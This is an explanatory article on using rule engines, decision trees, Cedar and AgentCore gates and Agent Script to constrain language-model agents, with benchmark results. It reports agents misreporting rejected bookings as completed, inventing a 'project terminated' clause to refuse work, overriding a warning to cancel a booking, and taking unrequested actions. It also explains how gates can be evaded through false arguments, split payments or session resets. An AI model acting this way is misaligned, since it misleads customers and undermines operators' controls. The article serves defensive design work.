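# Rule engines and decision trees as constraints on AI agents in high-stakes decisions

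## Rule engines, decision trees and language model agents

Rule engines and decision trees are ways of encoding a decision so that a computer reaches the same result whenever the facts are the same. A rule engine applies if-then rules to recorded facts. A decision tree is a branching series of questions in which each answer selects the next question, until an end point, or leaf, gives the decision. Insurers, banks and public offices have used both for decades. They matter again because of language model agents. In these programs, a language model repeatedly chooses the next step, which is either a message or a tool call (a structured request to run a function, such as cancelling a booking). Such an agent can make sense of a customer's rambling complaint, which a rule engine cannot, but its design does not guarantee the same result for identical cases.

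That is a nuisance in a shop but a serious problem in a high-stakes decision. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), whose company Aethis builds a rule engine for eligibility decisions, give two marks of such a decision that most people would accept. A wrong answer can cost someone citizenship, a benefit or a lot of money, and a regulator or court can demand an explanation that leads back to particular rules. They add that people can usually qualify by several independent routes, such as exemptions and waivers, and that those who depend on an exemption are the most likely to be wrongly refused. Difficulty of reversal is a third mark. An airline can pay a refund late, but it cannot easily give back a seat that it has since sold.

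### How a rule engine works

A rule engine needs a list of rules, a fact store and an interpreter that applies the rules to the facts. The fact store holds the typed facts that the rules may read. Each typed fact has a fixed kind of value, such as a date, an amount, or a yes or no. A rule's conditions are predicates, statements that are true or false of the recorded facts, such as "the ticket is basic economy".

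Take an invented refund policy for an airline:

1. If the request came within 24 hours of booking, record that the booking is in its grace period.
2. If the booking is in its grace period, the result is a full refund.
3. If the airline cancelled the flight, the result is a full refund.
4. If the ticket is basic economy, the result is no refund.
5. If the ticket is in any other class, the result is a travel credit.

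Rules 2 to 5 apply only while no result is on record. Suppose a traveller books a basic economy ticket at nine in the morning and asks for a refund at eight that evening, before the flight has left. The interpreter matches every rule against the fact store and finds that two fit, rule 1, because only eleven hours have passed, and rule 4. The simplest way to choose between them is to take the one higher in the list, so the interpreter applies rule 1, which adds a fact to the store. On the second pass, rules 2 and 4 fit. Rule 1 does too, but engines ordinarily do not apply a rule twice to the same facts. Rule 2 is higher in the list than rule 4, so the traveller gets a full refund. On the third pass no rule is left to apply, and the engine stops.

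If rule 4 is moved to the top of the list, the same traveller gets nothing. Both versions run without error and treat like cases alike, but only one is the policy the airline meant. Real engines choose between rules in more refined ways, such as by numerical priority or by putting rules that use the newest facts first. Whatever the method, it is part of the policy, even though it isn't written in any single rule.

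Forward chaining, the method in this example, starts from the facts and applies rules until no further conclusion follows. Backward chaining starts from a question, such as whether a full refund is due, and finds the rules that could answer it. It then treats the conditions of those rules as new questions, until they can be answered from facts on record or by asking someone.

### Decision trees and decision tables

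As a decision tree, the refund policy looks like this:

- Did the airline cancel the flight?
  - Yes: full refund.
  - No: did the request come within 24 hours of booking?
    - Yes: full refund.
    - No: is the ticket basic economy?
      - Yes: no refund.
      - No: travel credit.

A decision table sets out the same policy with a column for each predicate and a row for each rule. "Any" means the answer makes no difference.

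| Airline cancelled? | Within 24 hours? | Basic economy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Any | Full refund |
| No | Yes | Any | Full refund |
| No | No | Yes | No refund |
| No | No | No | Travel credit |

The table makes gaps easy to find. Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations, and the rows cover four, two, one and one of them without overlap, so every case matches exactly one rule. The tree adds an order to the questions, so a clerk never needs to ask about the fare if the traveller's flight was cancelled.

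Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) observed in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* that each complete branch of a decision tree corresponds to a single rule. They also noted that a tree suits only the kind of problem its designer had in mind and does not support arbitrary inferences from the rules. Trees can also become very large, since twenty independent yes-or-no questions can produce more than a million leaves. Since 2020, government-backed programmes in New Zealand, France and Germany have modelled legislation as visual decision trees. Simpson and colleagues cite earlier research that identifies the central obstacle as the growth of trees when exceptions have their own exceptions.

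### Expert systems and encoded law

Rule engines first became popular in the 1970s and 1980s as expert systems, programs that held a specialist's knowledge in the form of rules. Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University built MYCIN, which used several hundred rules and backward chaining to identify the bacteria behind a serious infection and recommend antibiotics. A physician could ask why it needed a piece of information and see the relevant rule. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, and it gave unsafe advice on cholera, which its rules did not cover. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote R1, later renamed XCON, for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which used it from about 1980 to check orders for its VAX computers, identify missing parts and work out how everything fitted together. R1 used forward chaining. Its rules grew into the thousands as the product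 range changed, and maintaining them became a substantial job.

Legislation looked easier to encode because its rules were already written down. In the summer of 1983 a student, Fariba Sadri, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into the logic behind the programming language Prolog, without expert legal help. Under the act's first clause, a person born in the United Kingdom after the act takes effect is a citizen if either parent is a citizen or settled there at the time of the birth. The Prolog rule has almost the same structure, but always puts the conclusion first, and the program works backwards from the conclusion to the conditions. About 150 of the roughly 500 rules for the whole act ran on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. To determine whether an imaginary Peter was a citizen in January 1984, the program requested his date and place of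 birth and his father's name. The user could type "why" to see the rule behind a question or "how" to see the derivation of the answer. Sergot and colleagues handled vague phrases such as "good character" by assuming that they applied and stating that assumption as a condition of the answer. Where the Secretary of State had discretion, they wrote an extra rule that applies only if the minister decides that it should. They stressed that none of this simulated legal reasoning, but they thought an airline might use the technique for its rules on refunds and reservations, which is very close to the setting in which researchers now test language model agents.

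### The agent loop

A language model produces text piece by piece, drawing each piece from probabilities that depend on all the text before it. An agent runs the model in a loop. For the airline and retail agents in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the developer places the policy, a written document that states what the agent may, must and must not do, in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the model's input. The model then generates either a message to the customer or a tool call. After a message, the customer's reply is added to the input; after a tool call, ordinary code runs the function and adds the result. The model runs again on the longer input, and the loop repeats until the conversation ends.

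The model interprets the policy rather than executing it, meaning that the policy makes some continuations more likely than others, but no program in the loop evaluates its sentences as true or false and acts on the result. For the airline in τ-bench, code enforces some rules, while others exist only as prose in the policy. If a tool call names a payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, the function detects this and returns an error. The baggage allowance, which varies with membership tier and cabin, is stated only in the policy. The agent fills in how many bags the customer must pay for, and the function does not check that number against the allowance.

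An early experiment suggests how loosely a policy written in prose can constrain a model. When Yao and colleagues deleted the policy from the prompt, GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%. It seems the model had mostly been acting on common sense that happened to agree with the rules. On the airline tasks, where the rules are more arbitrary, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Current models follow policies far better, but they are still interpreting prose, and the loop does no more to enforce the policy than it did before.

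### τ²-bench and pass^k

Much of the evidence on agents and rules comes from τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench. An agent serves the customers of an airline (50 tasks), a retailer (115) or a telecom company (114) under a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, so the agent may have to talk the customer through switching off airplane mode on a simulated phone.

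In the airline and retail tasks, a program compares the final database with the one the task's designers expected and checks that the customer received the necessary information. In the telecom tasks, it tests conditions such as whether the phone has service. This grading is quick and objective, but it mostly tests outcomes. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent can breach the policy by processing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still pass. Barres and colleagues found that in 13 of 100 airline conversations the simulated customer made a mistake that ruled out success. Of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, 24 have known errors in grading or specification, according to Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page. Sierra's 2026 release, *τ³-Bench*, corrected many tasks. Small differences between scores on the older versions therefore mean little.

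The usual measure is pass^k, the share of tasks on which an agent succeeds in all of k repeated attempts. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. With six successes in eight attempts, a task contributes 6/8, or 75%, to pass^1. To pass^4 it contributes 15/70, about 21%.

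An agent with an independent 80% chance of success on every attempt at every task has a pass^1 of 80% and a pass^4 of 0.8⁴, or 41%. Another agent that always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the other 20% scores 80% on both measures. A company could manage the second agent more easily, because once it knows which kinds of cases fail, it can use escalation, which means handing a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically. It can't predict which cases the first agent will fail.

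Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, reports in its post *τ-knowledge* that frontier models now routinely exceed 80% pass^1 in the airline, retail and telecom domains. They do much worse in the banking domain that Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) added in *τ-Knowledge*, where the rules are scattered across some 700 documents. GPT-5.2 led at the launch in March 2026 with 25.5% pass^1 and 9.3% pass^4, and GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. If every task were equally hard for GPT-5.5, its pass^4 would be about 2%, so it must be failing some tasks almost every time and passing others quite dependably. When Shi and colleagues gave agents exactly the documents each task required, the best pass^1 rose only to 39.7%, so evidently most of the difficulty was in applying the rules rather than finding them.

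Benchmarks from the autumn of 2026 give similar evidence. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Cao, 2026) tested sixteen systems on 555 rule-bound business tasks and found strict success rates between 64% and 84%. *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026) announced a benchmark of everyday personal tasks in November. According to *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, UA.News' summary of TechCrunch's reporting, the top model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all three identical runs for fewer than half of the tasks. About a tenth of the attempts that reached a broadly correct result still broke at least one safety requirement. Microsoft's ThinkingBox, described in *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026), runs each task twenty times. An agent with a 95% chance of success on each run would succeed on all twenty only about 36% of the time.

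### Where explicit logic can go

Explicit logic can be applied to an agent's actions through a gate, a check between the agent and its tools that allows or refuses each tool call. The model still conducts the conversation and may, for example, propose a refund, but the gate looks up the fare and the time of booking before the refund is issued. Badly written rules cause over-blocking, where the gate refuses actions that the policy permits.

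A rule engine can also make the decision instead of the model. The model then gathers the facts and explains the outcome, while the engine determines what the traveller gets. The engine can store a trace, a record of the facts, the rule version, the rules applied and the result of one decision, for an auditor to examine. If the model has entered the wrong booking time, the refund will be wrong, but the trace will show no error.

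Alternatively, a decision tree can set which question comes first and what follows from each answer. The model answers one question at a time, such as whether a traveller's angry email counts as a request to cancel. It cannot skip a step or add one, but its reading of the email still determines which branch comes next.

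## Showing an agent its rules, instructing it, and enforcing them

A developer who wants an agent to refuse refunds on basic economy tickets can apply that rule in three ways. The program around the model can display the fact that the ticket is basic economy, add an instruction not to refund it, or use a gate that rejects the refund call. All three use the same rule and lookup, but they rely on the model to different degrees. The model may miss a displayed fact or fail to follow an instruction, but it cannot get a refund past a working gate.

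Most evaluations test a finished system as a whole, so they cannot separate the effects of showing an agent its rules, instructing it to follow them, and enforcing them. In *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026) kept the rules, the model and the simulated conversations fixed and varied only how strongly they imposed the rules on the agent.

### The task-state machine

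The agent in their main experiment manages a purchasing project. The user sends a brief with the full plan, such as setting up a budget code, choosing a vendor and placing the order, then asks for steps one at a time, often out of order, and changes the plan midway. The record of where the project stands is a small structure, G = (V, E, σ, α):

- V is the set of steps named in the brief.
- E is the set of prerequisites. If the pair (u, v) is in E, step v requires step u.
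- σ gives every step one of four statuses: to do, blocked, done or cancelled.
- α is the set of finished steps that the user has explicitly authorised the agent to repeat for the current request.

Code works out each step's status from evidence. A step is "cancelled" if the user has called it off. Otherwise it is "done" if a valid receipt exists, "blocked" if any prerequisite is unfinished, and "to do" if none of these applies. The agent should carry out a requested step exactly once if it is "to do" or if the user has authorised a repeat. It should confirm that a done step is complete, name what is missing for a blocked step, and decline a cancelled one.

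To book a step, an agent must write a receipt, which is a line that combines the step's completion code with the work order number of the current request. Saying that it has finished is not enough. The code appears only in the brief and proves that the agent picked the right step, while the number proves that the work is new. A program can therefore grade every booking by exact matching, without a second model as judge.

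The agent's own model builds the machine by extracting the steps, prerequisites and codes from the brief. On each later request, a separate call to the same model, the matcher, identifies which step the user means and whether the user has ordered a repeat. Zhang and colleagues then compared four conditions:

- Raw transcript: the agent has the brief and the conversation so far, and must work out the status of each step itself.
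- Checklist: every user message arrives with a list of all the steps and their current statuses. The list comes from the simulator's own records, so it is always accurate.
- Directive: code adds one line about the requested step, for example that it is already done and the agent must not redo it. Nothing stops the agent from disobeying.
- Enforcement: the agent receives the same line, and a gate also rejects any booking of a blocked or cancelled step, or of a finished one without authorisation.

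### Why an accurate checklist was not enough

In one ten-step episode, the user asked for the delivery's insurance certificate on turn 15, and the agent booked it under work order W1941. On turn 20, the user asked the agent to sort out the delivery insurance and gave a new work order, W7375, but didn't ask it to redo anything. Under the brief, the agent should then confirm that the step is done and book nothing.

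With only the transcript, the agent booked the certificate again. With the checklist, it noted in its reply that the step was already marked as done, then booked the certificate anyway. With the directive, it cited the earlier work order and took no further action. It also booked nothing new under enforcement, so the gate had nothing to reject. On turn 37, the user reported a problem with the certificate and ordered a redo, so a second booking was then correct.

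To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues took 248 such turns from the raw-transcript condition and replayed each one with a single change. Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, repeated the finished step in 21% of replies when nothing was changed. In 42 of the 52 repeats they examined, the reply never mentioned that the step was done. The agent confirmed that the prerequisites were complete and booked, without checking whether the step still needed doing.

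Adding the checklist to the user's message cut the repeats to 10%, and the directive cut them to 1%. Placing the checklist in the system prompt had no effect. Erasing the agent's earlier booking from the conversation raised the rate to 79%, which suggests that the agent relied on its own past output to track what was finished.

### Results with and without reasoning

Each episode has 44 turns, including two requests for blocked steps, two mentions of finished steps, a question about a cancelled step and one genuine order to redo something. An episode succeeds only if the agent makes no errors. The table gives the share of 128 episodes with ten-step plans that succeeded. "Reasoning" means the model writes out its working before each reply.

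| Condition | Qwen3-235B, no reasoning | Qwen3-235B, reasoning | Qwen3.6-35B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Checklist | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Directive | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Enforcement | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

Under enforcement, a trivial program that books every request scores 0.99 behind the same gate as the agent, because the gate blocks nearly all the wrong bookings. A score of 0.98 therefore shows that the machine's record was accurate, but it is hardly evidence about the agent.

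The results also depend on how refusals are scored. The main scoring counts a refusal as a booking if it quotes the booking line. Under a more lenient scoring that allows for this, the larger model's four results without reasoning become 0.50, 0.79, 0.90 and 0.98. The order is unchanged, but the advantage of directives over the checklist shrinks from 29 points to 11, and the difference between directives and enforcement is no longer statistically significant. Under the main scoring, agents that kept their own unverified list of statuses also did surprisingly better than agents with the accurate checklist (0.70 against 0.55), but under lenient scoring the two are almost level, at 0.81 and 0.79.

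Reasoning removed much of the need for external control, but only when the brief stated the relevant rule. Without a sentence explaining that each step is performed once, Qwen3-235B with reasoning succeeded in 0.29 of episodes from the raw transcript. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest model in the study, succeeded in 16 of 32 episodes, and in all 32 when that sentence was added to the brief and reasoning was on. The record still helped models that reasoned. On fifteen-step plans with more prerequisites, Qwen3-235B with reasoning scored 0.63 from the transcript, 0.88 with the checklist, 0.95 with directives and 0.93 with enforcement. Developers using today's best models can probably expect gaps closer to these than to the large ones in the first column.

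The smaller model gained most from the gate because it complied with directives least often. On the fifteen-step plans, it followed 85% of the directives not to act, compared with 95% for Qwen3-235B and 100% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of this difference is an artefact of the text format. In more than half of the repeated steps that Zhang and colleagues examined, the smaller model first wrote that the step was done and that it would book nothing, but then wrote the booking line. When the steps were real tool calls instead of lines of text, it repeated a finished step in only 2% of replies.

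### Why a gate cannot make an agent act

A gate checks what an agent attempts, so it has nothing to check when the agent wrongly tells the user that a step is cancelled and makes no call. Fred Schneider proved in 2000 that a monitor whose only power is to halt a program can enforce exactly the safety properties, which are requirements that something bad never happens. Such a monitor can enforce "no cancelled step is carried out", but enforcing "every eligible step is carried out when the user asks for it" takes a mechanism that can add actions as well as block them.

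The errors that remained under enforcement fit this account. Across 1,280 episodes with Qwen3-235B, the agent failed 68 times to complete a step it should have completed. In 35 cases the machine had wrongly marked the step as blocked (over-blocking). In 17 the agent declined despite a directive to proceed, nine times because of a "project terminated" clause it had invented. In the other 16 it wrote the wrong code or work order number.

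Moving the directive from the user's message to the system prompt reduced success under enforcement on the fifteen-step plans from 0.98 to 0.69 for the larger model and from 0.97 to 0.26 for the smaller one, even though the gate was just as strict. The directive had less effect on the agents when it was in the system prompt, and refusing their wrong bookings did not lead them to make the right ones.

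The agent can also mislead the customer after a refusal. In the original design, the agent learned that a booking had been rejected only on the next turn, and with the smaller model, the replies to 70 of 86 rejected bookings read as though the booking had been made. Reporting the rejection within the same turn, before the agent replied to the customer, eliminated these false reports.

Enforcement can also permit actions that nobody requested. In a version with real tools, when asked for a blocked step, the smaller model sometimes carried out the prerequisites without being asked and then performed the step. The rules allowed each call when the agent made it. Enforcement scored 0.88 in this version, no better than directives, while a stricter gate that also refused unrequested steps scored 0.96.

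Finally, the gate depends on the matcher, a language model that interprets free text. Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the requests, so that "place the main equipment order" became "the major equipment acquisition". The matcher's accuracy dropped only from 100% to just under 98%, but over the many turns in each episode that was enough to lower enforcement from 1.00 to 0.78 and directives from 0.92 to 0.58. Scores in the transcript and checklist conditions did not fall. An agent that would have understood the reworded request obeyed when it was wrongly told, without qualification, that the step was already done.

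### Two outside tests

The designers of the purchasing project built it around this kind of failure, so tests on other people's benchmarks are stronger evidence. For the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the agent's model translated the written policy into 16 rules, and a gate checked each call that would change a booking against those rules before it ran. Every agent also had the full policy in its prompt.

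The gate raised Qwen3-235B's pass^1 from 0.39 to 0.54, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.04 to 0.26. Displaying the relevant facts and rules alongside the database results gave 0.52, and a warning that the agent could override by repeating the call gave 0.49. These three scores are too close to rank. The agent made 26 rule-breaking changes to bookings with no intervention, 8 with the warning, 4 with the rules displayed and none with the gate. In one conversation, the agent received the warning, accepted the customer's story that a colleague had promised a cancellation, and cancelled the booking as a goodwill gesture. Displaying the rules captures most of the gain in completed tasks, but it is not enough if a single prohibited cancellation is unacceptable.

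The gate made no measurable difference for Qwen3.6-35B (0.73 without it, 0.755 with it). This model is smaller than Qwen3-235B but evidently better at the job. It broke one of the 16 rules in only 3.5% of episodes, compared with 24% for Qwen3-235B. Most of its harmful changes used the wrong flight, payment method or passenger details in a transaction that the policy allowed, and eligibility rules cannot catch these errors.

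The other outside test is of a different kind. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, measure prospective memory, the ability to carry out an intention at the right later moment. The agent lives through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step it reads a short scene, chooses an everyday activity such as pouring coffee, and selects any postponed tasks that are now due. A task may depend on a cue in the scene, on the time or on a message, and the agent sees the clock and the messages only if it decides to look. The score combines missed tasks and false alarms:

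Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due tasks the agent selected, FP is the number of tasks it selected that were not due, and FN is the number of due tasks it did not select.

Models seem to find it harder to recognise when to act than to recall a fact. In *TriggerBench* (2026), models were almost perfect at retrieving information on request from inputs of 100,000 tokens (pieces of text), but did much worse when they had to act on it unprompted. Frequent prompting does not easily fix this. When Liu and Gabriel automatically reminded eight models every 30 simulated minutes to consider checking for hidden cues, false alarms rose from 199 to 489 and the average score fell from 60.0% to 57.8%.

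Zhang and colleagues ran their own conditions on the same week, using a record of each intention, its trigger and its status. The agent's model compiled this record from the text, so, unlike the purchasing checklist, it could contain mistakes. They tried one gate that blocked any task whose cue the matcher had not recognised, and another that blocked only tasks the record listed as finished or cancelled.

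| Condition | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Record displayed | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Directive | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gate based on the matcher's judgement | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Gate based on recorded status | 0.72 | 0.66 |

Displaying the record worked best for the larger model and tied for best for the smaller one. It showed the agent what each task was waiting for, and the larger model's false alarms fell from about eight per run to one. Enforcing the matcher's judgement hurt the smaller model because its matcher recognised only 37% of the tasks that were due. The gate refused about 22 selections per run, including about 17 correct ones. The gate based on recorded status had little to block, since PM-Bench removes finished tasks from the menu and an agent cannot repeat them.

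These are averages of four runs through a single simulated week, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. The fall to 0.55 is too large to dismiss, and its cause is clear. Code can look up whether a step is finished, but a model has to judge whether a scene contains the right cue, and putting that judgement inside a gate makes the model's errors binding without making its judgement any better.

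### Fixing the order of steps with Agent Script

A program can perform an action itself rather than rely on the agent, which a gate cannot force to act. Workflow engines have long done this for business processes whose steps a developer sets out in advance. Salesforce applies the idea to language model agents with Agent Script, a language that mixes ordinary code with instructions for the model. Agent Script is part of a version of Salesforce's agent platform that became generally available in February 2026.

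Salesforce says it built the product because prompts proved unreliable. In *Building Enterprise AI Agents That Are Both Autonomous and Reliable*, Mui describes a test in which a Salesforce engineer typed "my very valid and very verified email" to an early refund agent. The agent accepted this as proof of identity and prepared the refund. According to ben Izzy, in *Agentforce's Agent Script*, early versions relied on prompts like "do X, then Y, then Z", which were hard to trust when security depended on the order of the steps. Mui also rejects fully hard-coded decision trees, arguing that they break when a customer says something their designers did not anticipate.

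Agent Script gives a developer two ways to control an action. *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* (Shrivastava, 2026) explains that the `run` command executes the action whenever the code reaches it and its conditions hold, with no decision by the model. The developer can instead offer the action to the model as a tool, with an `available when` condition that keeps the tool off the model's list until the condition is true. In Salesforce's example of a bank transfer, code checks the account details, amount, transfer limit and balance, and the transfer tool appears only after all the checks have passed. Salesforce asserts that no conversational pressure can make the model call the tool before then.

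Salesforce's *Agent Script* describes three versions of an agent that handles returns. In the strictest, the customer must pass verification before the agent can look up the order, and the order must be eligible before the agent can issue a return. The model only extracts values, such as the order number, from the customer's messages and writes the replies. The middle version gives the model more freedom after verification, and Salesforce reports that most deployed agents resemble it. The loosest version also lets the model choose when to act and fill in most of the details, but keeps the conditions on looking up orders and issuing returns.

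Even in the strictest version, described as "fully scripted", the steps are tools that the model has to choose, and on every pass the model may reply to the customer instead. The script ensures that no return comes before verification, but not that a verified customer with an eligible order gets one. Only steps written with `run` can guarantee that the return happens.

Salesforce warns that its engine does not withdraw a tool after use, so the model may call the same action repeatedly while the condition for using it stays true, much as the purchasing agent repeated a step. The developer has to add a variable that blocks further calls. Salesforce also recommends enforcing business rules in a block of code that runs after the model responds, but the engine skips that block if an action's output is set to be displayed directly to the user.

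Salesforce released the language and its development tools as open source in April 2026, as TechTarget also reported, but scripts still run only on the company's own infrastructure. Salesforce supports its reliability claims with worked examples rather than error rates for agents with and without a script. A script makes the order of steps dependable if its conditions are correct and code, not the model, sets the variables they test. The model must still interpret what the customer meant, so a transfer to the wrong account can pass the checks on the limit and the balance.

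## Checking each action against hand-written rules

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the agent's own model wrote the rules that the gate applied. A company can also have its staff write the rules in a language designed for the purpose. Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), developed one such language, Cedar, and released it as open source. Cedar rules only determine whether a given person or program may take a given action.

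### One refund through a gate

Take again the airline that refunds basic economy tickets only within 24 hours of booking, and suppose that it also wants its staff to handle every refund of $1,000 or more. Leaving aside flights that the airline cancels, two rules in slightly simplified Cedar cover this:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.amount < 1000 };

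forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
when { context.input.fare == "basic economy" }
unless { context.input.hours_since_booking <= 24 };
```

The traveller who booked at nine in the morning asks for a $500 refund at eight in the evening. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The model generates a call to the refund function with three arguments: $500, basic economy, 11 hours since booking.
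2. The program that runs the agent sends the call to the gate instead of the refund function.
3. The gate collects the facts that the rules may read. Cedar sorts them into the principal (who is asking), the action, the resource (what the action applies to) and the context, which here holds the arguments of the call.
4. The gate evaluates both rules. The permit rule holds, because 500 is less than 1,000. The forbid rule does not, because the booking is only 11 hours old.
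5. The gate allows the call, the function pays the refund, and the program adds the result to the agent's input.

If the ticket had cost $2,000, no permit rule would match the call, and the refund function would never run. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* gives a similar example, in which a $1,000 limit allows a call for $500 and blocks one for $2,000. The agent then receives an error instead of a result. Jinno's *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine* quotes the error from an early version of Amazon's product: "Tool Execution Denied: Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement". The model runs again with the error in its input. It may correct the call, hand the case to a person, or tell the traveller that it cannot issue the refund.

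### How Cedar combines its rules

Cedar evaluates every rule. It allows an action if at least one permit rule holds and no forbid rule does, and otherwise denies it.

The last step is called default deny. If a developer gives the agent a new function for issuing vouchers and forgets to write a rule for it, the agent cannot use the function. This is over-blocking, but someone will probably notice it soon. In a system that allowed everything by default, the missing rule could go unnoticed until the agent had given away many vouchers.

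Because forbid overrides permit, a reader can understand a prohibition without looking at any other rule, and no permit rule added later can weaken it. The drawback is that exceptions have to go inside the prohibition. If the airline wrote its 24-hour grace period as a separate permit rule, basic economy travellers would still get nothing, because the forbid rule would override it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains that an exception inside a forbid rule doesn't grant anything. It only turns off that prohibition, so a $2,000 ticket would still be over the limit an hour after booking.

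The order of Cedar's rules doesn't affect the decision, whereas in the earlier rule engine it determined whether the traveller was paid. According to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*, the company used automated reasoning (software that constructs mathematical proofs) to prove that Cedar has all three properties. Cedar's conditions cannot contain loops or change data, which also keeps them fast. Developers report that a decision typically takes less than a millisecond.

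Cedar's treatment of errors is more debatable. If a rule tries to read an attribute that does not exist, Cedar skips the rule. Skipping a permit rule can only lead to a refusal, but skipping a forbid rule removes a prohibition. Cedar's designers considered refusing every request when any rule fails, but decided against it because an application that worked well with 100 rules might refuse everything after someone added a faulty 101st. Cedar reports the error along with its decision, so a cautious developer can have the application refuse in such cases.

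The proofs cover how Cedar combines rules, but they cannot establish that a rule matches what the company meant. In an example from *Understanding Cedar policies*, the stated requirement limits refunds to "$500 or less", but the rule permits only amounts below 500, so the gate would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

A companion tool, Cedar Analysis, finds other kinds of mistake by turning the rules into formulas. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a rule that requires a customer to be both a Gold and a Platinum member, which is impossible. Another rule permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers but has no effect, because a separate rule forbids all their refunds below $500. The tool can also compare two versions of a rule. In one example, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and an editor narrows the exclusion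 to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 units now gets the discount, even though the added condition looks stricter. These checks would not catch the $500 slip, since "below 500" is a consistent rule.

### AgentCore Policy and the case for an outside check

Amazon sells a gate of this kind as part of Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced the full release on 3 March. The agent's tool calls pass through a gateway, which checks each one against the company's Cedar rules and blocks any call that no rule permits. If the rules would refuse a tool in every case, the gateway leaves it off the list it gives the model. The gateway also logs each decision for auditors. The service can generate Cedar rules from plain English. In December, Pogorelec's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents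 from breaking company rules* (2026) reported on another Amazon service, which applies automated reasoning to agents' tool calls.

AWS argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted part of the system. A model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and does not reliably tell them apart. A sentence in a customer's email or a tool's output can therefore act as a command, which is how prompt injection attacks work. A rule in the system prompt is part of the same stream, so the model may follow other text instead. The gate reads only the call, and no wording in the conversation can change its rules. Checks in the code of each tool would be about as hard to get around, but AWS points out that a company with many tools would struggle to audit rules scattered among them. It also considers asking a person to approve every important action, but people who have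 to approve too many requests tire of checking them.

A call that goes through the gateway will not reach the tool if the rules forbid it, whatever anyone has said to the model. If the agent also has a direct connection to the booking database, the rules do not apply to what it does there.

The guarantee also covers only the agent's actions, not what it says, so an agent that is blocked from paying a refund can still promise one. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled about a bereavement discount. Checking the chatbot's tool calls would not have helped, because the harm came from its answer.

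### Facts that the model supplies

A gate can allow or block the wrong action if the facts it relies on are wrong. Cedar itself can use stored records, such as who owns a photo. In AgentCore, according to AWS's *Schema constraints*, a rule can read the caller's identity and the arguments of the current call; some of AWS's examples also use the clock. The model writes the arguments but cannot alter the login token that supplies the caller's identity.

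The airline's forbid rule takes both the fare and the age of the booking from the tool call's arguments. If the model enters "flexible" because the traveller insists that the ticket is flexible, the rule doesn't apply and the gate allows the refund. One of AWS's own examples has the same weakness. It forbids refunds more than 90 days after an order, but takes the order date from the tool call.

The limit on the amount is safer, even though the model writes that number too, because the function pays the same amount that the gate checks. A false entry therefore can't get around the limit. But if an argument describes a fact about the world, such as a fare class or a date, the call can still do damage when the argument is false, so the gate or the tool has to check that fact in the airline's records.

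### Rules about a series of calls

Cedar evaluates each request separately, so after the gate blocks a $2,000 refund, the agent could propose two refunds of $999 and one of $2, and each would pass. To prevent this, a rule must account for earlier calls.

AWS released Dogwood, a language for such rules, in the summer of 2026, and AgentCore supports it. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that a Dogwood rule can test whether something happened within a given period, how often it happened, or what a series of amounts adds up to. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a sale of shares only if an approval for the same stock and number of shares came back within the past hour. An airline could check a fare the same way, by requiring that an earlier lookup of the same booking had returned a flexible fare, so that the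 fare type would come from the database and not from the model.

Hand-written rules are easy to get wrong. InfoQ describes an AWS example in which transfers are capped at $5,000 and an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment. If the rule adds up completed transfers, the total is still zero when each request arrives, so all $6,000 goes through. Adding up requested transfers instead would block the third.

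Cedar's analysis tools cannot check rules that depend on earlier calls, which is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Each session has its own history, and the program that calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier, so every count restarts from zero when that program supplies a new identifier. AWS plans to add rules about what must eventually happen, but a gateway that only blocks calls cannot enforce them.

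### How many requirements a gate can enforce

The largest study of hand-written checks is *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a Carnegie Mellon University paper by Hong, She and colleagues (2026). They call checks in ordinary code "symbolic guardrails" and checks in which a second model judges what the agent does "neural guardrails". They argue that researchers have concentrated on training and neural guardrails and neglected simple checks.

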